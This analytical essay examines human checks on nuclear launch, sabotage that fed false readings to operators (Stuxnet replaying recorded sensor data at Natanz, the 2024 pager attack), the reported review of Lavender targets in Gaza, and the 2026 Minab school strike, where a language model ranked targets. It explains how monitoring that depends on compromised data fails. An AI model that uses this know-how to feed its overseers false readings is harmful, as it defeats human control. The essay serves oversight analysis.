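Letting any one of several officials consent would reduce the delay but also weaken the check. Suppose each official has an 80% chance of being reachable in time during an attack and, independently of the others, a 70% chance of refusing a wrongful order. A president planning a wrongful first strike has time to ask them all in turn and needs only one to consent.

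| Officials who may consent | Nobody reachable during an attack | Wrongful first strike blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% |
| 2 | 4% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 34% |

The figures are invented, but the conflict between the two columns is real. Most proposals avoid it by exempting retaliation, so the second official has a say only in first use. Delay is then a weak objection, though a state planning a surprise first strike would still lose some secrecy. However, the exemption removes the check when a false warning is most dangerous.

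Making the second official independent is harder. A president chooses his cabinet and can dismiss its members, so a defence secretary may refuse less often than an outsider would. The second official would also receive the same briefing and list of options as the president. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear option, which would at least reveal one source that both officials were relying on.

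Opponents argue that the Constitution does not let Congress give a subordinate a veto over the president's orders, because the president commands the armed forces. Supporters reply that Congress has the power to declare war and control government spending. The courts have not settled the matter. A ban on first use without a declaration of war seems easier to defend than a subordinate's veto, because it relies on powers that the Constitution gives to Congress.

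In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) argues for changing the launch decision itself as well as the people who make it. He would remove both first use and launch on warning from the president's options and build a command system able to survive an attack. The president would then have time to consult and to wait for better information before retaliating. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, defenders of prompt launch answer that the president can already choose to wait and that having both options strengthens deterrence.

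### Proposals in 2026

The war with Iran gave the debate new urgency. On 7 April 2026 Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Later that month a former CIA officer claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had blocked Trump from using the nuclear codes. International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports that nobody has corroborated the claim and that the White House called it false. In May, Slovic and McDermott's *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) argued that the president showed psychological traits that could lead to unwise nuclear use. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), proposed requiring the president to consult congressional leaders before first use, except in a declared war or when a nuclear attack is truly imminent.

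One bill before Congress, the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, would require extra certification before some strikes. Another, H.R. 8902, would require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if war had not been declared, but would not give Congress a veto. A third, the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, would forbid spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike.

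Sirota, in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, quotes that last bill's definition of first use. It covers any nuclear attack made before the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies. Two officials would therefore have to confirm the strike even before a retaliatory launch. If "has been" means that a warhead has landed, the bill would also rule out launch on warning, though its sponsors might say that missiles in flight count as a strike.

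The bill's prospects look poor. Members of Congress have introduced versions since 2017, and an opinion article from early 2026, Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*, counted 26 co-sponsors in the House, seven in the Senate and no hearings. *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported that by 1 November more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran. None of the bills appears to have become law by early December, and the president can still order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval.

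## Operators deceived by sabotaged equipment

Honest, well-trained staff can watch a machine carefully and still fail if an adversary controls what it shows them. The best-documented example is Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010 and that targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Like a Patriot crew in automatic mode, the plant's operators were on the loop, meaning that they supervised an automated process and could intervene, although they were not deciding whether to fire a weapon.

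### False readings at Natanz

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Natanz ran them in linked groups of 164, called cascades. Their rotors are fragile, and too much gas pressure or the wrong speed can break them. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the control-systems specialist Ralph Langner found two separate attacks in the code, one on pressure and one on speed, which popular accounts usually merge.

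The first attack, on pressure, took over the computers that protected the cascades and recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. It then closed valves so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out, while the control-room screens replayed the recording in a loop. Automatic alarms did not sound because they relied on the same readings. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) dates this attack to late 2007 or earlier. It affected six of the 18 cascades in a module, which could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operator suspicious.

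The speed attack followed in 2009 and was much cruder. It drove the rotors well above their normal speed for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. It suspended the plant's own control program rather than replaying a recording. Any display that depended on that program would have kept showing the last speed from before the attack, which looked right because rotor speed is constant in normal operation.

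Neither attack needed a traitor at the plant. The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet, but Langner thinks contractors unknowingly carried the software in on laptops and memory sticks they were allowed to bring.

### Why the staff suspected the centrifuges

Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was an obsolete European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen, and it broke often even when nobody interfered with it. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put the failure rate at up to 10% a year. Iranian engineers had therefore built a protection system that isolated vibrating centrifuges so that the rest of the cascade could keep running. Its screen showed working centrifuges as green dots and isolated ones as grey. Grey dots were so common that they appear in official press photographs of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008.

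Langner argues that the attackers took advantage of this. They could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but engineers examining the wreckage would have found the cause fairly easily. He estimates that well over half the cost of developing Stuxnet went into hiding it, and believes the attackers wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives and leave Iran's engineers doubting their own competence. His account of their intentions is less certain than his account of what the code did, because he inferred the intentions from the code and the plant's design.

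Blaming the centrifuges was a reasonable mistake. Operators of unreliable equipment can easily miss sabotage because they already have an explanation for whatever goes wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of sabotage in a given month is 1%, that sabotage causes a cluster of breakages 80% of the time, and that ordinary faults cause such a cluster in 20% of months. After a cluster, the probability of sabotage is still only about 4%. If ordinary faults caused a cluster in only 0.5% of months, the probability would be about 62%.

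### Discovery and damage

In 2007 someone submitted a sample of the pressure attack to a public virus-scanning service, where nobody recognised it as malicious for about six years. *Countdown to Zero Day*, a book on the affair, reports that IAEA inspectors noticed in January 2010 that centrifuges were failing at an unprecedented rate, which apparently baffled the technicians replacing them. Five months later a small Belarusian firm discovered Stuxnet because computers it was trying to fix in Iran kept crashing, not because of anything on the control-room screens. The speed attack had by then been circulating for at least a year.

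It is unclear when the plant's own staff understood that their equipment had been sabotaged. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, claimed in November 2010 that vigilant Iranians had caught the virus before it did harm. A few days later Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team ran no tests of its own in 2010 and followed his group's published findings.

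The damage is also uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used IAEA inspection reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. About 5,900 were spinning in early November 2009, so at a normal failure rate of 10% a year, roughly 150 would have broken over the next three months. If all 1,000 failed in that period, the rate was nearly seven times normal.

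That is strong evidence of an unusual problem but weaker evidence of its cause. Albright and colleagues thought one module might have contained badly made centrifuges, though this did not explain why the machines had run for so long before failing. They could not confirm that Natanz used the type of motor controller the code targeted. Enriched uranium output also rose significantly in the same months, though it stayed far below what the centrifuges should have produced.

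By February 2011 the three were more confident. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that they now believed Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges. The Iran Times quotes their judgment that the Iranians "were unlikely to know what caused the breakage". Langner is more cautious about the effect, because nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause. Yet he puts the delay to Iran's programme at two years, which is hard to reconcile with that caution.

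### Checking a system through its own display

The attack on Natanz falsified the data behind the operators' screens, so they had no accurate readout to check, whereas the crew of the Vincennes could have found the airliner's true altitude by looking at one. The Natanz case was not automation bias, because the operators had no contrary reading to ignore.

Replayed readings look normal even during an attack, so operators cannot use them to tell whether one is under way. Adding people or alarms that rely on the same data does not help, because they would all fail for the same reason.

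The table continues the invented example, starting from the 4% chance of sabotage after a cluster of breakages. The separate gauge misses an abnormal state one time in ten and gives a false alarm one time in a hundred.

| What the operator observes | Chance of sabotage |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 4% |
| The compromised display looks normal | 4% |
| Ten colleagues agree that it looks normal | 4% |
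| A separate gauge looks normal | 0.4% |
| A separate gauge looks abnormal | 79% |

At Natanz, hearing gave staff one way to check the centrifuges without relying on the sabotaged control system. Langner points out that experienced staff would have heard 164 or more centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets in the cascade hall. Engineers could also have found that the control program had stopped running, but they would have needed a reason to check.

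### The claim about Syrian radar

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. Syrian air defences failed to stop the aircraft. Press reports soon claimed that Israel had broken into the air-defence network and hidden the aircraft from its operators. Another account attributed the failure to a hidden switch in imported computer chips.

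These claims rest on unnamed sources and speculation, and no government has confirmed them. Israel acknowledged the raid in 2018, but that does not show how the aircraft got through. Ordinary jamming, an attack on a radar site, a low approach or a slow Syrian response could each have let them through.

Jamming usually fills a radar screen with noise or leaves obvious gaps, so the operator knows she cannot see and can telephone another site. A false picture of an empty sky would give her no reason to call. The Syrian case, if true, would be the closest military parallel to Natanz, but the public evidence is too weak to support any conclusion about how air-defence crews respond to such deception.

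### Pagers and radios, September 2024

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. Hand-held radios exploded the next day, some near funerals for people killed the day before. Within days, Lebanon's health ministry had counted at least 37 dead and about 3,000 injured, including children and other civilians. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged in November that he had approved the pager operation.

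Hezbollah had turned to pagers because Israel could use mobile phones to track and overhear its members. Its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, had told them earlier that year to give up their phones. A pager that only receives messages is much harder to locate, but buying a large number of identical devices gave Israel a single supply chain to sabotage.

The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, which said that a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. Hungary's government said that this firm was a trading intermediary with no factory in the country. The buyer could therefore learn little from the brand about who had built the pagers. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Hezbollah had passed the pagers through security scanners and noticed that the batteries ran down quickly. Hezbollah still handed them out. As at Natanz, a known symptom could have an innocent explanation,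 since poor batteries are common.

Hardware had been sabotaged before the pager attack in Lebanon. According to Langner, Iran's nuclear programme received manipulated mechanical and electrical equipment before Stuxnet. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with power units that Iran bought in Turkey. That equipment was part of the production process, whereas the pagers in Lebanon were the means of command itself, and they delivered genuine messages until the day they exploded.

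### When nobody trusts the equipment

The explosions injured many people who passed on orders and also made the surviving devices unusable. On 19 September, a Hezbollah member with a safe radio had no quick way of knowing it was safe. Throwing it away was sensible for him, but the movement lost its communications when thousands of people did the same.

The alternatives were couriers, who were slower, and meetings, which exposed commanders by gathering them in one place. On 20 September an Israeli air strike in Beirut killed Ibrahim Aqil, a senior Hezbollah commander, and other officers of the group's elite force who were meeting him. Some observers connect the meeting with the loss of the pagers and radios. The connection is plausible but unproven, because commanders had met in person before and Israel had other sources of intelligence.

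Distrust also spread to people whose equipment had shown no fault. Iranian security officials told Reuters within a week that the Revolutionary Guards had ordered members to stop using communication devices and had begun inspecting all kinds of equipment. The response at Natanz also disrupted operations. Albright and colleagues concluded in 2011 that Iran had limited further damage mainly by shutting down many cascades for months.

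For a nuclear command system, such doubt threatens the "always" half of the always/never requirement. In the earlier example of a crisis, an alarm had a 91% chance of being real. If the officer believes there is also a one in a thousand chance per hour that an enemy will forge an alarm, her estimate falls to 47%, even if the enemy cannot forge one. The same doubt could make a crew question a valid launch order, or lead a government to mistake a broken communications link for the start of an attack.

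### Independent checks and their price

Operators can check a suspect system by measuring the physical process independently, which requires a separate sensor, a separate line and preferably a separate display. Having many instruments does not guarantee independence. Langner compares the cascade hall at Natanz to an intensive care unit because of its many sensors and cables, but their readings passed through controllers that the attackers had compromised. The American command posts of 1979 and 1980 had fewer sources but could reach them directly. An independent sensor costs money to install and maintain, and it produces false alarms of its own. When it disagrees with the main display, the operator learns only that one of them is wrong. Engineers can stop a plant while they find out which, but a warning officer with five minutes may have to decide without knowing.

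Physical inspection can reveal whether a device's contents match its label. If a share *s* of a shipment is sabotaged and an inspector opens *k* devices, the chance that she handles at least one sabotaged device is 1 − (1−*s*)*ᵏ*. With *s* at 1%, opening 100 devices gives her a 63% chance, and opening about 300 gives her 95%. Opening devices takes skilled labour and may ruin them. She must also recognise the sabotage when she sees it. If she uses a scan that cannot detect the alteration, the whole shipment will pass, however many devices she scans.

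Sabotaged software is also hard to detect. Langner describes the first version of Stuxnet as almost indistinguishable from a legitimate engineering file, and virus scanners mainly recognise malware that someone has already identified. He recommends redesigning and reorganising plants so that such attacks do less harm, and he expects this to take years.

Buying equipment from several suppliers makes it less likely that one act of sabotage will affect all of it. This may have helped at Natanz, where Stuxnet attacked only if it found enough motor controllers of two particular makes. Iran had changed suppliers several times to get round export controls, and Albright and colleagues suggest that some cascades may have escaped because they used other makes. This might explain why one module showed no obvious damage, though the operators may instead have replaced its broken centrifuges quickly.

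Buying from more suppliers also gives an attacker more ways in. If each of two suppliers independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 0.25%, but the chance that at least one is rises to nearly 10%. That trade-off is good if either supplier's equipment can do the whole job and staff compare the two, but bad if a single sabotaged part can disable the system. An army with two makes of radio must also train people on both, stock parts for both and make them work together. Even then, the two makes may not be independent, because both brands may buy the same component from one factory.

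### American weapons and nuclear command

Larger systems take more work to check for sabotage. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American nuclear command, control and communications consist of 250 ground, space and airborne systems. The Pentagon is replacing many of them, which can remove old weaknesses, but each new system also brings suppliers and software that somebody has to check.

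Recent official findings give little indication of how exposed these systems are. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened an audit in January of whether the Pentagon is effectively reducing cyber risks to its high-risk nuclear command systems, but no public result appears to have followed by early December. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 costly programmes, including the Sentinel nuclear missile and new missile-warning satellites. It tracks whether programmes complete their main cybersecurity assessments before important milestones, which a programme can do even if its assessment finds serious weaknesses.

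GAO found that, between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes on a fast-track route began with immature technologies. GAO was concerned about delay rather than sabotage, but the finding is also relevant to sabotage, because operators who expect unfinished equipment to malfunction may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault.

Earlier GAO audits found cybersecurity gaps at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. According to FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*, the agency had fully implemented four of six basic cybersecurity practices for its ordinary computers, including those used in weapon design, but had not fully implemented continuous monitoring. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* adds that the agency was still trying to list the weapons and manufacturing equipment that might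 be vulnerable. Neither audit found that anyone had tampered with a weapon.

In 2018 the GAO reported that Pentagon testers had found serious cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined between 2012 and 2017. In one test, operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for their system. In another, the intrusion alarm worked correctly, but the crew had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red.

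## Target approval in Gaza, 2023 and 2024

Israeli intelligence officers who approved people as targets in Gaza could reportedly check the underlying intelligence, but their commanders reportedly did not require it. The operators at Natanz, by contrast, had no accurate readings to check. The claim about Gaza comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published in April 2024. Its sources are six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and the Israeli military rejects their account. Both sides agree that people had a role between the software's output and the bombing, but they dispute what those people did.

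### What the systems do

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, points analysts to buildings and other structures that an armed group may be using. The military first used it in Gaza in May 2021. Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, later said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in one day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that he was describing the 2021 operation, not the war that began in October 2023, and was counting proposed targets rather than strikes.

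Lavender is used to identify people as potential targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) reconstructs its probable method from a lecture given in February 2023 by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Engineers feed an algorithm surveillance data on people whom the army already believes to be militants. The algorithm finds characteristics these people share, then looks for them in everyone else. This is called positive-unlabelled learning, because the algorithm has examples of suspected militants but no list of confirmed civilians to compare them with. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and officers decide how high a score makes someone a potential target.

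A book by the unit's commander gives examples of what could raise a person's score in such a system: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These are poor clues in a war, because people who have fled their homes also move often and borrow or replace phones.

A third tool, Where's Daddy?, tracks the phones of marked people and alerts the military when one of these people enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works.

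### Who approved a target

In Israel's earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, the army targeted only senior commanders in their homes. An officer had to cross-check the evidence against each commander, find his address and establish when he was there. After Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank, and the list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands.

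About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use. After that, the sources said, officers had to treat Lavender's selections more or less as orders, and no rule required them to read the underlying raw intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

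B. added that a strike still depended on an estimate of how many civilians it would kill. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior operative.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) describes a much stricter process. In an account published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) states that a trained analyst must independently examine anything The Gospel suggests, and that an authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. It says an operational commander separately decides whether to strike, after weighing that strike's military advantage against the expected civilian harm. The IDF describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence, and says a person's presence in it can't be the sole basis for an attack. The IDF also told the Guardian that it does not use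 artificial intelligence to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

Much of this describes rules, and an army can require an independent examination even if its officers spend only 20 seconds on it, as Abraham's sources describe. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. But the IDF and Abraham's sources cannot both be right about whether commanders allowed officers to skip the examination.

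### What later evidence adds

The table shows what each of the main claims rests on.

| Claim | Evidence | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender and The Gospel exist and assist analysts | The military's own publications | Confirms it |
| Software scores people by their likeness to known militants | A Unit 8200 officer's lecture; anonymous officers | Denies using AI to predict who is a terrorist |
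| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers | Denies that a kill list exists |
| Some reviews took about 20 seconds | One anonymous officer | Says its rules require independent examination |
| The only check on a junior target's identity was his sex | Anonymous officers | Says its rules require independent examination |
| About 10% of marks were wrong | Anonymous officers, describing an internal sample | Gives no figure |
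| Officers could risk 15 or 20 civilians for a junior operative | Two anonymous officers; later, military records and further interviews | Says thresholds existed but never gave automatic approval |

The claim about civilian casualties has gained the most support since 2024. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) summarises a separate investigation based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The investigation found an order, issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, that let mid-ranking officers authorise strikes on low-ranking fighters at the risk of killing up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledges that it used numerical thresholds, but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that the officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive. It is still disputed whether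 officers exercised that judgment.

In the 2026 documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff describe how the military chose and bombed its targets. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) reports that they describe widespread use of AI to gather intelligence, much of it faulty. But Abraham co-directed the film and drew on his earlier reporting, so the film isn't an independent check on his article. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* adds that the witnesses talk about different subjects, so they do not all corroborate one another. Abraham has replied that the Guardian, which produced the film, had access to the raw material, and that the film-makers verified the witnesses' identities and the cases they discussed.

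The military argued, in a rebuttal reported in Ynetnews' *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, that most of the witnesses had worked in intelligence and saw only the early stages of planning a strike. The Guardian answered that some had taken part in final authorisation. The military's objection has some force against claims about what commanders finally approved, but less against B.'s account, because checking a target's identity is an intelligence officer's job.

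No later source appears to have independently confirmed the figures of 37,000 people, 20 seconds or 10%. But the military's statement that it does not try to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which one of its officers described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* observes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

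### What the reported figures imply

If officers had reviewed all 37,000 people for 20 seconds each, the work would have taken about 206 hours, or three weeks for one person working ten hours a day. This is only an illustration. The number of marked people changed whenever officers moved the threshold, and 37,000 was its peak. Nobody claims that every marked person went through B.'s check or that the air force bombed them all.

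Spending an hour on each person would have taken 100 analysts about a month of twelve-hour days. The army may not have had 100 trained analysts to spare, and an hour may be too little to establish that someone belongs to an armed group. Still, a suspected junior militant asleep at home does not require a decision within minutes, as an incoming missile does. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish the shortage of time inherent in nuclear warning from the shortage in Gaza, which they attribute to superiors who wanted people to keep pace with the machine.

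An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrong entries before review. Even if the officers reported the sample correctly, that number is uncertain. With a sample of 300 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2,400 to 5,000 wrong entries. The error rate also depends on the threshold. B. said that the army attacked people with lower scores on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Suppose 10% of 27,000 high scorers are errors, and a lower threshold adds 10,000 people, of whom 30% are errors. The list would then contain 5,700 wrong entries, or 15%, although the original sample would still show 10%.

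The number of these errors that checking a person's sex can catch depends on how many of the people marked by mistake are women. The table covers 3,700 wrong entries, on the assumption that the officer always identifies the person's sex correctly.

| Share of wrong entries who are women | Errors caught | Errors left | Error rate after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,700 | 10% |
| One in ten | 370 | 3,330 | 9.1% |
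| Half | 1,850 | 1,850 | 5.3% |

If Lavender's wrong entries had been a random sample of the population, the check would have removed about half of them. But the mistakes that Abraham's sources described involved police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Many of these people would be men. The check would expose the mistake if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son or brother, and B. said that most of Lavender's errors were of the second kind. Listening to the voice for an hour instead of 20 seconds, or having a second officer listen, would not catch these errors.

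### Biased reviewers or permissive orders

Automation bias is one explanation for such a cursory review. B. said that officers checked more at first and stopped once they saw that the system was usually right, which resembles what experimenters find when people work with reliable machines. Amoroso and colleagues suggest that subordinates may also have copied their superiors' lenient habits, and that officers risk personal blame if they wrongly overrule a machine but can blame the machine if they wrongly follow it. They quote an officer who worked with The Gospel and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. If automation bias was the main problem, training, more time and displays that show contrary evidence should help.

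The other explanation is that commanders chose a low standard and the reviewers applied it. Most of what Abraham's sources describe fits this better. They said the army measured the error rate before approving the use of Lavender's lists, and knew the remaining check would not find the errors. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one told him. Another defended the practice, saying it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant. An officer ordered not to look at contrary evidence is obeying a policy rather than showing automation bias, even if she trusts the machine.

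B. said that when the army lowered the civilian limit for junior operatives to five, attacks became very difficult because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. When the army raised the limit again, the strikes could go ahead. On this account, people refused strikes when their orders gave them grounds to, which makes it less likely that they were simply approving whatever the software proposed. But this is one man's recollection, and it concerns the casualty estimate rather than the identity check. Better evidence would come from records of how often officers rejected a marked person, and whether they did so more often when they had seen contrary evidence, but no such records appear to be public.

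More than one of these explanations could be true. Commanders may have trusted the sample too much, especially after the threshold changed. B. preferred the machine to a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Nobody has published an error rate for human analysts in the same weeks to compare with Lavender's.

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that political leaders wanted more destruction than the old procedures could produce. He cites a newspaper report that, two days into the war, the chief of staff told Prime Minister Netanyahu the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu answered that he didn't care about targets. This is an opinion essay that relies on a second-hand account of a cabinet meeting. If the account is accurate, it shows pressure for more strikes at the top of government, but not what orders reached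 the officers who reviewed Lavender's output.

If the policy was the main cause, better reviewers would change fairly little. Suppose officers propose 100 strikes on homes, ten of the targets are civilians marked by mistake, and each strike would also kill three bystanders. The figure of three is invented, but it is close to Israeli military officials' estimate of two or three civilians killed per militant in the war as a whole, according to The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026).

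| Arrangement | Strikes | Wrongly marked people killed | Bystanders killed | All civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current review and limit | 100 | 10 | 300 | 310 |
| Perfect identification, same limit | 90 | 0 | 270 | 270 |
| Current review, stricter limit (one bystander per strike) | 100 | 10 | 100 | 110 |

Reviewers who never made a mistake would reduce civilian deaths by 13%, while a stricter limit would reduce them by 65% even if review stayed as careless. The stricter limit would also let some targets escape while officers waited for a better moment.

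Amoroso and colleagues consider the reported practice unlawful, partly because an army that knows a tenth of its targets are wrong accepts the near certainty of attacking civilians. That argument alone might also rule out targeting by human analysts, who make errors too, and an army may know roughly how many. Their other argument, that the army failed to take feasible precautions, seems stronger because officers could have read intelligence that was already available. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss another legal analysis, which found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. These legal arguments depend on the reported facts and do not confirm them.

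A reviewer can check a proposed strike against the standard she has been given. If that standard allows 20 civilian deaths for one junior fighter, an attentive officer who applies it correctly will approve strikes that kill 20 civilians. To prevent those deaths, she would have to refuse an order that her superiors and their lawyers had cleared. She would also be judging one house at a time without seeing the total, which only the people who set the limit could add up.

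## Targeting and intelligence errors in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The dispute over Gaza was partly about how much civilian harm commanders allowed, but even a strict limit on civilian deaths would not have protected this school, because the American target database listed it as a military site. That spring, American forces also came close to boarding a Chinese vessel because of a chatbot's mistake about its cargo, but officials discovered the mistake before anyone acted on it. In both cases, people made the decisions with false information.

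### From the database to the strike

American forces planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson compares it to "Google Earth for war", a map whose dots show what is at each place and whether it is friendly. She says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that the system takes in more than 179 data feeds.

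Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and recommend munitions. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, scanned and summarised documents inside Maven. Military Times adds that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 afterwards.

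In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures have little bearing on Minab because they measure object recognition in images, and the Minab compound was probably a *deliberate target*, which planners select in advance.

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, describe how such a target reaches a commander. Analysts study a site and enter it in a database. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, keeps a target list built over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. A commander then decides whether to strike.

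Doctrine also includes *target vetting*, an optional check on whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that no commander would think of skipping it on the first day of a campaign. According to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of that newspaper's report, CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it began vetting them.

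The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database. He said in a documentary that rules required a review of each developed target every three to five years, but that records went years without one. He also said analysts warned their superiors, who considered the level of upkeep acceptable. This is one man's account, but it is consistent with what happened at Minab.

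### The school at Minab

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, less than 100 yards from a naval installation. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images dates the wall between them to some time between 2013 and 2016. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that the separating walls and entrances seem to have been finished by 2017. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

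In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

According to a New York Times report cited by NDTV, the satellite images used for targeting were seven years old and did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the walls and football pitch, which were already visible in 2018. The reported age may be approximate, or the images may have shown the changes and nobody understood them. The second explanation would fit Albergotti's report that officials failed to recognise subtle changes, and in that case newer images might not have helped.

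In late February the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming air assault, which left staff less time to finalize the targets. In earlier conflicts, preparing a proposed target list could take hours. Maven did much of that work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

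The Pentagon also employs specialists who map where civilians are and suggest ways to attack that endanger them less, but none of them reviewed the Minab site. Military Times, citing Politico, reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut CENTCOM's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one around the time of the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that such cuts had contributed to the error.

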